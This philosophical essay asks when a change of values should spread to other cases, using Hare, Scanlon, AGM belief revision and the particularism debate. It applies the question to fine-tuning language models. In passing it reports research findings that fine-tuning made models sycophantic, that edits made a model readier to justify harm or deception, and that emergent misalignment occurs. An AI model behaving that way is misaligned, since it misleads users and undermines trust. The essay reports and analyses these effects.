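# When a Legitimate Change of Values Should Generalize Broadly

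## A change of values, the reason for it and how far it spreads

People change their values, and developers change the values of AI systems by training them. These changes are rarely limited to the case that prompted them. Someone who gives up one kind of lie may start to object to others, and a language model trained on one kind of question may also change how it answers very different questions. Whether such a broad change is a warning sign or should be expected depends largely on why the agent changed.

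Suppose a medical adviser has for years falsely told patients that a treatment nearly always works, to spare them worry. She then stops because people need true information to decide about their own lives. That reason is not specific to medicine. It also seems to cover an investor whose broker calls a risky fund safe and a buyer whose dealer calls a faulty car sound, since they too have to decide on false information. It seems not to cover a novel, a bluff at poker or a patient who has asked not to hear the prognosis. In those cases some further fact, such as the players' agreement to a game with bluffing in it, appears to stop the need for true information from being a reason at all. Philosophers call such a fact a *disabler*.

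### Revision, reach, spread and drift

A *value revision* is a change in what an agent treats as good, bad, required or forbidden. An agent's answer can also change without a value revision. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. Some may have reconsidered, while others were perhaps tired or inattentive, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which.

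Genuine revisions also differ in kind. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes replacing a value, adding a new one and refining one already held. Her example of refinement is Clara, who first thinks of honesty as not knowingly saying false things and later extends it to rule out deception that involves no false statement. The adviser's change is probably similar, since she is likely to have had some regard for honesty before. Ammann adds the condition that the change could have gone another way. Otherwise, a critic may say that a fixed, latent value has merely unfolded.

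This condition is related to an older puzzle, which the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) presents as a dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If my new values are continuous with my old ones, I am only working out the implications of who I already was. If they are not, the change is not my own doing. Callard answers that the dependence between values can be teleological, so that a person's present steps depend on the value she is trying to acquire. The dilemma is less troubling in the adviser's case. Accepting the reason may have been a real change, which could have gone differently. Her later disapproval of the broker is mostly a matter of working out what she has already accepted, which is why an observer who knows her reason can predict it.

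A *reason* here is a consideration that counts for or against an action or judgment. Its *reach* is the set of cases to which it applies, whether or not the agent has noticed them. The *spread* of a revision is the set of cases in which the agent's judgment or behaviour actually changes. Reach depends on the reason and the facts of each case, whereas an observer can measure spread. The adviser's reason applied to the investor on the day she accepted it, even if she didn't think about investors until a year later.

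*Drift* is a change in values that isn't supported by any reason the agent accepts or would accept on reflection. Many researchers use the word more loosely. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated characters in conversation, a character has drifted if its overall position on a value differs from its position in the first two conversations. This is a workable measure of stability, but by it the adviser drifted when she stopped lying. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the narrower sense because it distinguishes changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation.

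### Four possible results

Let R be the reach of the reason and S the spread of the change. Four results are possible:

- **S matches R.** The adviser objects to false reassurance for patients, investors and car buyers, and still enjoys novels and poker.
- **S falls short of R.** She stops misleading patients but sees nothing wrong in the broker's sales talk.
- **S exceeds R.** She objects in all the cases the reason covers, and also condemns fiction and forces the prognosis on the patient who declined it.
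- **S lands on the wrong cases.** She condemns fiction while continuing to excuse the broker, so that S both omits part of R and includes cases outside it.

The size of S does not distinguish these results. One adviser might have a change of mind about fifty kinds of sales fraud, and another about fifty novels. An observer also needs some view of what R contains to classify a result, and people can disagree about that in good faith.

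### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first adjust the weights using enormous amounts of data (pre-training) and then refine the resulting model. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers may give the model responses to imitate, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). The model uses the same weights for many topics, so fine-tuning it on medical examples can change its answers about cars.

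Developers worry about side effects because these are common and hard to foresee. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight openly available models on 15 values, one at a time. The models also began to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any of the values made them more validating and sycophantic. Such effects can depend on earlier training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), training on documents linked two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brought out the other. The most alarming case is emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begin to behave harmfully in many other areas.

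The names of values are little help in predicting how far a change in one will spread to others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on single values and measured the effect across 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how far training on one shifted the other. The correlation was 0.45 for similarity between the models' internal activations, recorded as the models applied each value in context. Similar wording is a poor indicator that two values share a reason, so the weak correlation doesn't show how much of the spread was justified.

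### Two ways to judge a spread

Many engineers consider a change to a model safe if it affects little else. The idea is clearest in *knowledge editing*, which means altering single facts in a trained model. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the usual criteria, which are that the model should give the new answer, still give it when the question is reworded, and leave unrelated answers unchanged. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) is stricter, and classes effects on other facts as a side effect that editing methods aim to eliminate completely. For fine-tuning more generally, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes the aim as a large gain on the target task with as little loss as possible on others. This is a milder demand because it concerns only lost performance, not every change.

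Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, carry the small-footprint idea over to values. They steer a model toward one of the ten basic human values in Schwartz's theory, a standard scheme in psychology, and measure the other nine before and after. Any rise in a non-target value counts as "value leakage":

leakage = max(score after steering − score before steering, 0)

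With an earlier steering method, pushing a model toward achievement also raised power and stimulation. Yang and colleagues instead intervene on a small set of individual neurons, and report much less of this effect on other values on average. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) recommends that developers change prompts where that is enough, and reserve fine-tuning for values that prompting doesn't change.

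There are good reasons for this caution. A developer cannot list every case a change might affect, and usually cannot see which consideration produced the change. A small change is easier to test and reverse, and people who disagree about ethics can still agree that it is small. If training for empathy also makes a model flatter its users, a developer who limits how much the training changes the model has some protection even if they didn't anticipate the flattery.

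The opposing position is that the reason for a change should determine how far it spreads. For facts, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that an edit which changes nothing else can be a failure. If a developer edits a model to place Rome in France, the model should also place the Colosseum in France. But an edit should change only what follows from it. If it gives the musician Prince a new sibling, his mother and existing siblings should stay the same. The three editing methods the researchers tested changed the target fact effectively but often failed to update the facts that followed from it.

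Later work measures both kinds of error. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an older and fairly small model. On average, the edits changed about 63% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Such disturbance is the factual counterpart of a change of values that spreads to the wrong cases. The unintended effects can also be moral. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a model that had undergone factual edits produced digressions about Soviet and Albanian politics and became more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers detected almost none of this.

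*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, supports the reason-based position for values. The researchers trained a model on examples in which an assistant declines unethical shortcuts similar to those in their tests, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses were more likely to include ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. They warn that training on the tested situations may fix the symptom and leave the underlying problem. The better responses may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that much narrower training can improve behavior broadly. They wrote sets of ethical principles, used them to revise a model's answers in a single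 category of harmful request, such as harassment, and fine-tuned on the results. The models then behaved better across safety categories, including ones the researchers had filtered out of the training data. A measure that treats every change outside the trained category as an error would count this improvement as one.

The two positions agree that changes in unrelated cases are bad, but they differ on related ones. Yang and colleagues find that the leakage remaining under their method falls mostly on related values. On the small-footprint view, this leakage is still error, though of a more tolerable kind. On the reason-based view, some of it may be correct, since a reason to care about the people near you could well be a reason to care about strangers. The leakage score can't be used to resolve this disagreement because it contains no information about reasons.

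The dispute is hard because the implications of a value are less settled than those of a family relationship. Everyone can work out what follows from a new sibling, but it is less clear what follows from "people need true information to decide about their own lives", and a determined advocate could stretch the phrase to excuse nearly any change after the fact. The reason-based position is therefore only as good as its account of how far a reason extends. The small-footprint position avoids this difficulty, but by its standard the best result is an adviser who stops lying to patients and goes on helping the broker.

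### What makes a change legitimate

Whether a change is *legitimate* is a separate matter. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a collection of essays by Ammann, is about AI systems that might cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. Ammann uses "legitimate" procedurally, as political philosophers do when they discuss institutions, to describe how a change came about, not whether the new value is good. One reason is that when a person's values change, so do the standards by which they would judge the change.

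Ammann's examples all end in a love of jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks and comes to appreciate the music; he could have stopped at any point. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make her love it. Finley watches whatever a recommendation algorithm suggests and becomes obsessed. Ammann regards Daniel's change as largely legitimate, Elsa's as largely illegitimate and Finley's as a mix of the two. She proposes that the difference lies in how far the person determined the process and remained able to slow, halt or redirect it. She offers this as a starting point, not a complete account.

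Readers challenged her on this in the comments. One pointed out that people absorb the values of each new social group they join, at first as a sort of mask and later sincerely, and that this is mostly fine although it hardly looks like self-determination. The same reader found problems with other tests too. A test that rules out interference with the brain seems to rule out antidepressants. A test of free choice seems to allow them, but a person could also freely accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes her one per cent more like a murderer, and so more willing to take the next pill.

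Another reader argued that some changes are acceptable even if nobody can correct them midway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. The reader suggested that the person's present self and a better-informed later self might both approve of such a change. Ammann replied that there may be no single better-informed self to consult, and no way of knowing what it would accept. She grants that her criterion would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she accepts this because she fears much worse outcomes without the criterion.

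*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, draws a similar line in its criteria for judging when an AI system has distorted a user's values. Under these criteria, a user who reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically her own has undergone genuine moral learning, even if her position changed. Such tests are harder to apply to an AI system's own values. A model cannot halt its own fine-tuning, so almost no training would be legitimate on a literal reading of Ammann's criterion. A usable version would probably have to consider who authorised the training and whether they can still correct it.

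None of these tests depends on how far the change spread. Comparing spread with reach tests coherence, which is whether the agent applies its reason wherever the reason holds. Suppose a cult had drugged the adviser until she believed that people need true information to decide about their own lives. Her judgments might then change for patients, investors and car buyers, and stay the same for novels and poker. Spread would match reach perfectly, but the process would be no better than Elsa's. If she accepts the reason, the change would not even count as drift, because drift concerns a lack of supporting reasons, not how the agent acquired them. The match can also be perfect when the reason is bad. An adviser who decides that anxious people are unfit to run their own lives may deceive them consistently. Conversely, an adviser who reached her view freely, over months of reflection, may not apply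 it to investors because she never thought about them.

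## Why accepting a reason commits one to every case it covers

An adviser who has never thought about investors has not contradicted herself, because she has expressed no view of the broker at all. Yet her reason for being honest with patients already bears on him. The argument for this has three steps:

1. I judge this act wrong because it has feature F.
2. "Because it has F" cites nothing peculiar to this act. Other acts can have F too.
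3. So if another act has F, and no relevant difference separates the two, I must judge it in the same way or give up F as my reason.

For the adviser, F is giving someone false information when they need the truth to make a decision about their own life. The broker's sales talk has this feature. If the adviser can't find a relevant difference between the investor and the patient, she has to either object to the sales talk or admit that F is not her reason for objecting to false reassurance.

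The argument depends mostly on the second step, in which citing a reason commits a person to a view about other acts. A person who simply recoils from an act, and can cite nothing about it, takes on no such commitment. *The Language of Morals* (Hare, 1952) uses an example close to the adviser's. Someone who decides not to say a thing because it is false acts on a principle, which Hare gives as "Never (or never under certain conditions) say what is false". The decision combines this principle with a statement of what the person would in fact be doing. Hare allows that a decision could in theory lack a principle, but a person who gives falsehood as the reason has supplied one. The words in brackets matter because a person who can add any conditions she likes can make the principle cover as little as she likes.

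### Hare on universalizability

The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed the idea most fully in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A judgment is *universalizable* if making it commits a person to a similar judgment about everything that is exactly like the first case or like it in the relevant respects. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, traces the thesis to Hare's account of descriptive words. Calling one object red commits the speaker to calling other objects red if they resemble it in the relevant way, because the rule for using the word is general. On Hare's view, moral words are also partly descriptive. An act is good or bad because of its other properties, so it makes no sense to hold that two acts are alike in every other respect but only one of them is good.

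Hare regarded this thesis as a point of logic with no moral content. Someone who violates it has made a logical error rather than a moral one. The thesis therefore cannot show that lying is wrong, only that a person must choose between judgments she cannot consistently hold together.

Hare's main example concerns debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to have their debtors put in prison. B is inclined to say that he ought to imprison A for not paying. But the same reason applies to B's own debt, so he must also accept that C ought to imprison him. Hare also thought that moral judgments are prescriptive, which means that a person who sincerely accepts "C ought to put me into prison" must also accept "Let C put me into prison". B is unwilling to accept that, so he has to withdraw his judgment about A. The argument holds even if C would never take action, since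 an imagined case with the roles reversed is enough.

Hare considers several ways B could avoid the argument's conclusion. B can use "ought" in a private sense that does not extend to similar cases, but then he is no longer justifying his conduct morally. He can decline to make any moral judgment, which the argument cannot prevent. He can be what Hare calls a fanatic, someone so devoted to the principle that he accepts his own imprisonment. But he will most likely claim that the two debts differ. Hare tests such a claim by asking whether B would let the same feature count when someone else has it. "I am the creditor here" fails because B would not accept it from C. "A gambled the loan away" may pass if B accepts that gambling would count equally against him.

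Hare also specifies that we should ask B what he says now about a case in which he is the debtor, rather than what he would say if he were the debtor. B can dismiss an answer to the second question as an opinion he doesn't actually hold.

The adviser's case needs only part of Hare's argument. His argument against B depends on B's aversion to prison and on the claim that moral judgments are prescriptive, both of which critics can dispute. The adviser only has to notice that her reason applies to the investor, without imagining being lied to herself.

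Alasdair MacIntyre objected even to the universal part of the thesis. As Lemasters recounts, he thought that Hare had mistaken the logic of one kind of morality, roughly the liberal kind, for the logic of all morality. A pacifist may sincerely say that he ought to take no part in war but refuse, on moral grounds, to condemn responsible people who fight. MacIntyre also used Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. The student can decide on one course and allow that another person in the same position might blamelessly choose the other. MacIntyre added that we may blame people for being morally inconsistent, but we still understand what they mean.

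Don Locke, who also criticized Hare, thought that MacIntyre's examples failed as objections. The student can decline to blame someone in his position for staying at home and still judge that the person acts wrongly. Or he may hold that each person in this position ought to follow his own sincere conviction, in which case two students could rightly act differently under the same principle. Locke still thought that Hare's thesis came close to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different.

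MacIntyre's objection is a real difficulty for a claim about every moral judgment, but less of one for the three-step argument, which starts from a judgment made for a reason. If the pacifist refuses to fight because all killing is wrong, he must give some account of the soldier's killing, even if he has a separate reason for not blaming the soldier. If he refuses because he has taken a religious vow, his reason covers other people who have taken the vow, but not the soldier. Locke's charge is harder to answer, and the answer depends on what counts as a relevant difference.

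Another worry about basing the requirement on the meaning of moral words is that a person could replace them with a similar vocabulary that lacks the requirement. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, defends Hare's theory but regards this as its main gap. He replaces Hare's argument from moral concepts with a Kantian one, on which universalizability is an unavoidable condition of being an agent. A less ambitious approach is to look at what it means to treat something as a reason.

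### The generality of reasons

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that if I judge a consideration to be a reason for me to do something in my circumstances, I am committed to a claim about the reasons other people have, or would have, in relevantly similar circumstances. The commitment comes from treating the consideration as grounds for a conclusion, rather than merely feeling drawn to the act. It applies to reasons of every kind, so nobody can escape it by giving up moral language.

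The qualification "relevantly similar circumstances" matters because Scanlon's later book, *Being Realistic About Reasons*, treats a reason as a relation between a fact, a person, that person's circumstances and an action. Russell's review of the book, also titled *Being Realistic About Reasons*, gives the example that there is reason to save a drowning child if you are a good swimmer. A bystander who can't swim faces the same fact but may have no reason to jump in, though he surely has one to call for help. Accepting the swimmer's reason therefore commits someone to the same view about other people who can swim well enough.

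Personal reasons may seem to be an exception. Suppose the adviser says that she must be honest with these people because they are *her* patients. This appears to cite something peculiar to her. A formula from Thomas Nagel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out, shows how such a reason can still be general. For Nagel, every reason corresponds to a predicate R, a general description that may or may not be true of an event. The rule is then:

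if an event A fits R, every person p has a prima facie reason to bring A about

"Prima facie" here means that other reasons may defeat this one. The predicate R can refer to p. If R is "A keeps p's own patients properly informed", it gives every adviser a reason to inform her own patients but not another adviser's. If the adviser thinks that the relationship matters because patients rely on her, she should accept that a broker has the same kind of reason toward clients who rely on him, but she need not conclude that she has any duty to his clients.

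The generality of reasons is central to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's account of judicial decisions, first in the article "Giving Reasons" (1995) and later in the textbook *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). In the textbook, he observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who carries an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A physician who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has a reason to do so for similar patients, though other reasons may outweigh it in a particular case. Similarly, the adviser has to accept that something counts against the broker's sales talk, but there may also be reasons in its favour.

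A reason can rest on another reason, which is usually broader. When the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), it treated the ban as one of a larger class of laws restricting contraceptives, and objected to the whole class because such laws restrict privacy. As Schauer points out, lawyers could then appeal to privacy in cases that did not involve contraception. The adviser can also give more than one level of reason. She may say that false reassurance leads patients to choose the wrong treatment, which doesn't apply to brokers. If someone asks why that matters, she may answer that people need true information to decide about their own lives, which does apply to the broker's client. An observer who hears only her first answer will probably underestimate how many cases her view covers.

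Schauer describes the commitment as presumptive. If I tell a friend that I give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, he may ask me to support another charity that does the same. I can reply that the charities differ in some other respect, or that I have run out of money, but I owe him a reply. Courts sometimes fail to give one. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. That reasoning would also have covered racially motivated wills, trusts and trespass claims, but the Court was unwilling to go that far. Schauer takes such behaviour as a sign that a court did not take its stated reason very seriously. The judges may also have had a sound but narrower reason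 and expressed it badly.

Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people come to rely on both. A court that gives a broad reason restricts itself in future cases whose details it can't anticipate, so it may prefer to give a narrow reason or none. This commitment has a different source from the one Scanlon describes. An adviser who never tells anyone why she stopped lying has given others nothing to rely on, but if she accepts the reason, she still has to apply it consistently to every case it covers.

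### Principles that fit only one case

In *Moral Argument*, Bennett (1960) discusses an older and sharper form of Locke's suspicion that universalizability is trivial, in response to a paper Hare published before *Freedom and Reason*. For any judgment, a person can construct a principle that describes the case completely and condemns whatever fits the description. The principle is universal in form, but it commits her to nothing about any case that differs even slightly.

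Bennett first adds that the principle must mention some but not all of the features of the case. This excludes a complete description but still allows a nearly complete one. The adviser could condemn false reassurance given to a retired teacher with a heart condition, on a wet Tuesday, in a room with green chairs, and leave out the colour of the curtains. Her principle would then apply to more than one possible case, but probably to no other case that ever occurs.

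Bennett then stops tightening the definition and considers an argument between two people. One condemns an act because it is A, and claims that all A acts are wrong. The other describes an A act that the first person does not think is wrong. The first person then revises her principle to condemn only acts that are both A and B, her critic looks for a counterexample to the new principle, and so on. Bennett thinks these revisions can be perfectly honest, because people often accept a principle before they can formulate it. He also grants that the first person need never lose, because at each stage she can either condemn the new act too or add another feature to the principle.

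Both moves may have a drawback, however, because she must be prepared to call each feature she adds morally relevant. In Bennett's example, a person can condemn one act but not a similar one only by including the agent's skin colour in his principle. If he believes that skin colour is irrelevant and can find no other difference, he has to condemn the similar act too or withdraw his original judgment.

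Suppose the adviser tries to exempt the broker by restricting her principle to patients. She must then hold that being a patient makes the difference, and she can expect someone to ask why. She may answer that patients are frightened and depend on a person who knows more than they do. But the same is true of a pensioner who is afraid of losing her savings and depends on a broker, so the adviser's reason covers the case she wanted to exclude. She could insist that being a patient matters for no further reason. That position is consistent, but she may find it hard to believe, though not as hard as believing that green chairs matter for no further reason.

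This is a good reply to the charge of triviality, but it does not settle which features really are relevant. Bennett's test relies on what the person can honestly accept, so someone who sincerely thinks that skin colour matters will pass it. Bennett believes the argument is still useful in that case, because it shows listeners what the judgment rests on and may lead them to stop supporting the speaker. Consistency also does not guarantee that a feature which matters in one case will matter in the same way in another, as the philosophers known as particularists emphasise.

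The principle may also have had nothing to do with the original judgment. It is enough for Bennett that the person now accepts the principle and now regards her judgment as one she makes only because of it. In his phrase, a moral judgment must be "rationalisable on demand". An adviser who exempts brokers after being challenged may be getting closer to what she thought all along, or she may be inventing an excuse. The principle's wording alone doesn't show which, though its length is some evidence, since Bennett doubts that anyone who ends up with a principle running from A to Z had accepted it from the start.

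### Why minimal change is not local change

A supporter of the small-footprint view could accept all of this and still think that an agent should change as little as possible. Logicians who study belief revision share this ideal, but it does not lead them to favour local changes. Their standard theory, AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It describes how an ideal reasoner would accept a new belief while giving up as few old ones as possible.

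Let K be the set of everything the reasoner believes, and let Cn(X) be the set of everything that follows logically from X. The theory assumes that K already contains all its own consequences, so that K = Cn(K). Now the reasoner accepts a new belief p. If p is consistent with K, the revised set, written K * p, is:

K * p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

The reasoner keeps all her old beliefs, adds the new belief p, and adds whatever follows from p and the old beliefs together. Many of these consequences follow from neither p nor her old beliefs alone.

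Suppose the adviser has just given up her belief that false reassurance is harmless, and has no opinion yet about brokers or car dealers. Among other things, K contains these beliefs:

- False reassurance gives patients false information where they need the truth to decide about their own lives.
- The broker's sales talk does the same to investors.
- The dealer's sales talk does the same to car buyers.
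- A novel does not do this to its readers.

She now accepts p, the belief that there is a reason against any act that gives people false information where they need the truth to decide about their own lives. Her revised set therefore contains a reason against each of false reassurance, the broker's sales talk and the dealer's. It contains no new judgment about novels, so she keeps whatever view of them she had. If K had described fifty kinds of sales fraud in the same terms, the revision would have produced fifty new judgments and still been minimal.

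If she tried to make a smaller change by accepting p but not the judgment about the broker, she would have to give up another belief to stay consistent. The judgment follows from p and her belief that the broker's sales talk deprives investors of information they need. Accepting p gave her no reason to doubt that belief, and the wider change would let her keep it.

The result is different if she accepts only a verdict. Let q be the belief that there is a reason against falsely reassuring patients. Nothing about brokers follows from q and K, so the minimal revision is local. A change confined to patients is the right size for someone who has accepted q but too small for someone who has accepted p, so people who disagree about the proper size of a change may have different inputs in mind.

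Often the new reason conflicts with something the agent already believes. Suppose the adviser had always thought that nothing whatever counts against the broker's sales talk. Then p is inconsistent with K, and she has to remove something before she can add it. In the notation of the theory:

K * p = Cn((K ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p})

Here ¬p is the denial of p, and K ÷ ¬p is what remains of K after she removes enough that ¬p no longer follows. She can make room for p by giving up either her approval of the broker or her belief that his clients need the truth from him. Both options are logically consistent, and choosing between them in AGM requires further information, such as a ranking of how firmly she holds each belief.

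AGM describes ideal reasoners, but nobody draws every consequence of what they believe. So it is more plausible as an account of what people are committed to believing than of how they actually think. On this reading, the revised set corresponds to the reach of the adviser's reason, given the facts as she understands them, rather than to its spread.

The theory also concerns beliefs, which are true or false, whereas Hare thought that moral judgments are partly prescriptions. Its basic structure should still apply to values, because they can support and conflict with one another in similar ways. B's trouble over his debts comes from such a conflict between prescriptions. Other parts of the theory apply less well. In AGM's logic, adding information never cancels a conclusion, but learning that two people are playing poker can remove the objection to a bluff. The adviser would have to write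 such exceptions into p or use a different logic. AGM also has no measure of the strength of reasons, so it can show that she has a reason against the broker's sales talk, but not that he ought to stop.

AGM starts from the assumption that the reasoner accepts p, and covers only how the rest of her beliefs should change. But when the adviser sees that her reason also counts against the broker, she may decide that it was never a good reason and look for a different one to support her honesty with patients. The new reason will cover its own range of cases. She can't consistently keep the original reason and exempt the broker if she recognises no relevant difference between the cases. Consistency doesn't determine whether she should extend the change or drop the reason.

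## What stops a reason from applying, and what to do when it seems to go too far

Before the adviser decides whether to extend her change of mind or drop her reason, she should check that the reason counts in the case that troubles her. It can fail to settle a case because the feature it depends on is missing, because a disabler (a condition that stops the reason from counting) is present, or because stronger reasons outweigh it.

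A novel lacks the feature. It contains hundreds of false sentences, but its readers know the author made them up and don't base decisions on them.

A disabler stops a feature from counting as a reason, even though the feature is still present. Suppose a patient tells her adviser that she doesn't want to know her prognosis, and that if she ever asks in a weak moment, the adviser should say something cheerful. She later asks, and the adviser says that things look good. The answer is false and the patient still has decisions to make that depend on it, so the feature is present, but her earlier request seems to stop it from counting against the lie. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* contrasts disablers with *enablers*, which are conditions that must hold for a consideration to be a reason. The patient's ability to understand what she hears may be an enabler.

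A reason can also apply but be outweighed. Suppose a car crash has injured a man and killed his wife. He asks the adviser whether his wife survived, because he has to decide who will look after their children. His heart is failing, and his doctors expect the news to kill him before they can operate, so the adviser tells him that his wife is alive. He needs the truth and hasn't waived his claim to it, so the adviser's reason still counts against the lie, but saving his life counts for more.

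The adviser's reason applies to this lie even though she approves of telling it. She would also have approved when she thought false reassurance harmless, but she now sees something against it. Väyrynen notes that a moral consideration outweighed by stronger ones remains in force and may leave duties of regret or compensation. The adviser should therefore prefer an evasion to a lie if an evasion would keep the man alive. She should tell him the truth once he is out of danger, and probably apologise. She owes no apology to the patient who asked for a cheerful answer. An observer who records only whether she calls each lie permissible would miss this difference, and might wrongly conclude that her change of values did not extend to the injured man's case.

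Philosophers sometimes disagree about whether a fact disables a reason or outweighs it. In his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), Garrett Cullity argues that there is no reason at all against lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. We avoid deceiving people out of respect for their pursuit of their own ends, and the murderer's end deserves no respect. Someone else might say that there is still a reason against lying, but that the victim's life easily outweighs it. Both would tell the lie, but only the second person would have anything to regret.

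### Holism and the particularist challenge

Other facts may be able to reverse a reason as well as stop it from applying. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known *particularist*, a philosopher who denies that morality depends on general principles. His main argument starts from *holism*, the view that the force of a reason depends on its context. Something that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to the next, or may even count against it.

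Dancy applies this to reasons of every kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he imagines someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for this person it is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, an act's being illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

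*Moral Generalism* (Väyrynen, 2006) discusses two moral examples. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason if you stole the book from a library. In the second example, adapted from Dancy, a woman has promised to do something. Her promise seems to give her a reason to do it only if nobody tricked her into promising, she was sane at the time and the act is not itself immoral. A holist says that the promise alone is her reason and that the other facts are conditions for its being one. The same distinction applies to ordinary causes. Water, light and nutrients make a plant grow, and a frost would stop it, but the absence of frost does not make it grow.

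Holism is a claim about what could happen, so even if a reason counted in the same direction in every case that ever occurs, a holist could still call this an accident of the circumstances.

Holism, if true, threatens the argument that accepting a reason commits a person to every case it covers. The adviser knows that her reason counts when she is talking to a patient. But if a reason can lose or reverse its force whenever the context changes, she can't infer that hers also counts when the broker is talking to an investor, because some difference between medicine and finance might always disable it. Dancy, who accepts something close to this, thinks we learn from other cases how a feature might matter in a new one, not how it must. An observer then couldn't tell from the adviser's reason which cases it covers, and so couldn't say whether her change of values had spread too far.

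This conclusion requires more than holism, however. In the other half of the symposium, Richard Holton describes a compost heap whose worms thrive at a certain level of acidity. Adding alkaline material improves a heap that is too acidic and harms one that is already alkaline, but a gardener can easily write down a rule that accounts for the heap's acidity. To exclude such rules from ethics, a particularist must add that endlessly many facts could make a difference, so nobody could ever finish the rule.

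Some generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that this would make moral knowledge impossible. People sometimes know that an act is wrong, and they couldn't know this if they first had to rule out infinitely many disablers. Väyrynen thinks this argument is incomplete because it doesn't explain why the limits of human knowledge should restrict how complex moral facts can be.

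### Building the conditions into the reason

An *atomist* about reasons holds that the adviser's reason never loses its force. On this view, she states only a shortened version of it. Her full reason for not telling a particular lie is that it would give false information to someone who needs the truth to decide about their own life, has not asked to be spared it, has not agreed to a game of bluff, and so on. The full reason counts against all and only the acts that fit this description.

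One argument for atomism is that a fact can be a reason only if it is enough to make it true that there is a reason. The patient's need for the truth is not enough, since she might have waived it, so the absence of a waiver must be part of the reason. Cullity thinks this confuses a reason with everything that has to be true for it to be one. Suppose birds damaged the grapes in a vineyard, but would have left them alone if the trees next to it had flowered before the harvest. If those trees never flower that early, a sensible explanation of the damage wouldn't mention that they didn't do so this year. Similarly, an adviser who has no cause to think about waivers can explain to herself why she is being honest without mentioning them.

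Atomism faces another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes to a critic named Price. If reasons are large collections of facts, the same reason may seldom recur, and it is doubtful whether people ever act for reasons in this sense. The words "and so on" are also a problem. Väyrynen's *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004) describes the usual debate. A generalist says that we have a reason to do what we would enjoy, a particularist mentions sadistic pleasure, and the generalist changes the reason to non-sadistic enjoyment. The particularist can then look for another exception, or insist that the reason was always enjoyment and the lack of sadism only a condition. Väyrynen doubts that this exchange can settle anything, because each side relies on its own view of what the reason was.

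Much of this dispute does not affect how broadly the adviser's reason applies. An atomist and a holist can agree that nothing counts against the cheerful answer and that something counts against the broker's sales talk. They differ only over whether the patient's request bears on the content of the reason or on the conditions for having it. Neither view alone gives the adviser a way to complete the list of exceptions.

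### Hedged principles

Väyrynen's solution is to replace the list with an explanation. If a consideration is a moral reason, he argues, something must explain why it is one, and he calls this its *normative basis*. Promises may give us reasons because keeping them sustains a useful institution, or because it respects the expectations we have created. A principle can refer to its basis without listing any exceptions. Väyrynen calls such a principle *hedged* and gives it a general form. Let F be the feature that provides the reason and M a moral property such as wrongness:

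necessarily, any x that is F is M because it is F, provided that x instantiates R

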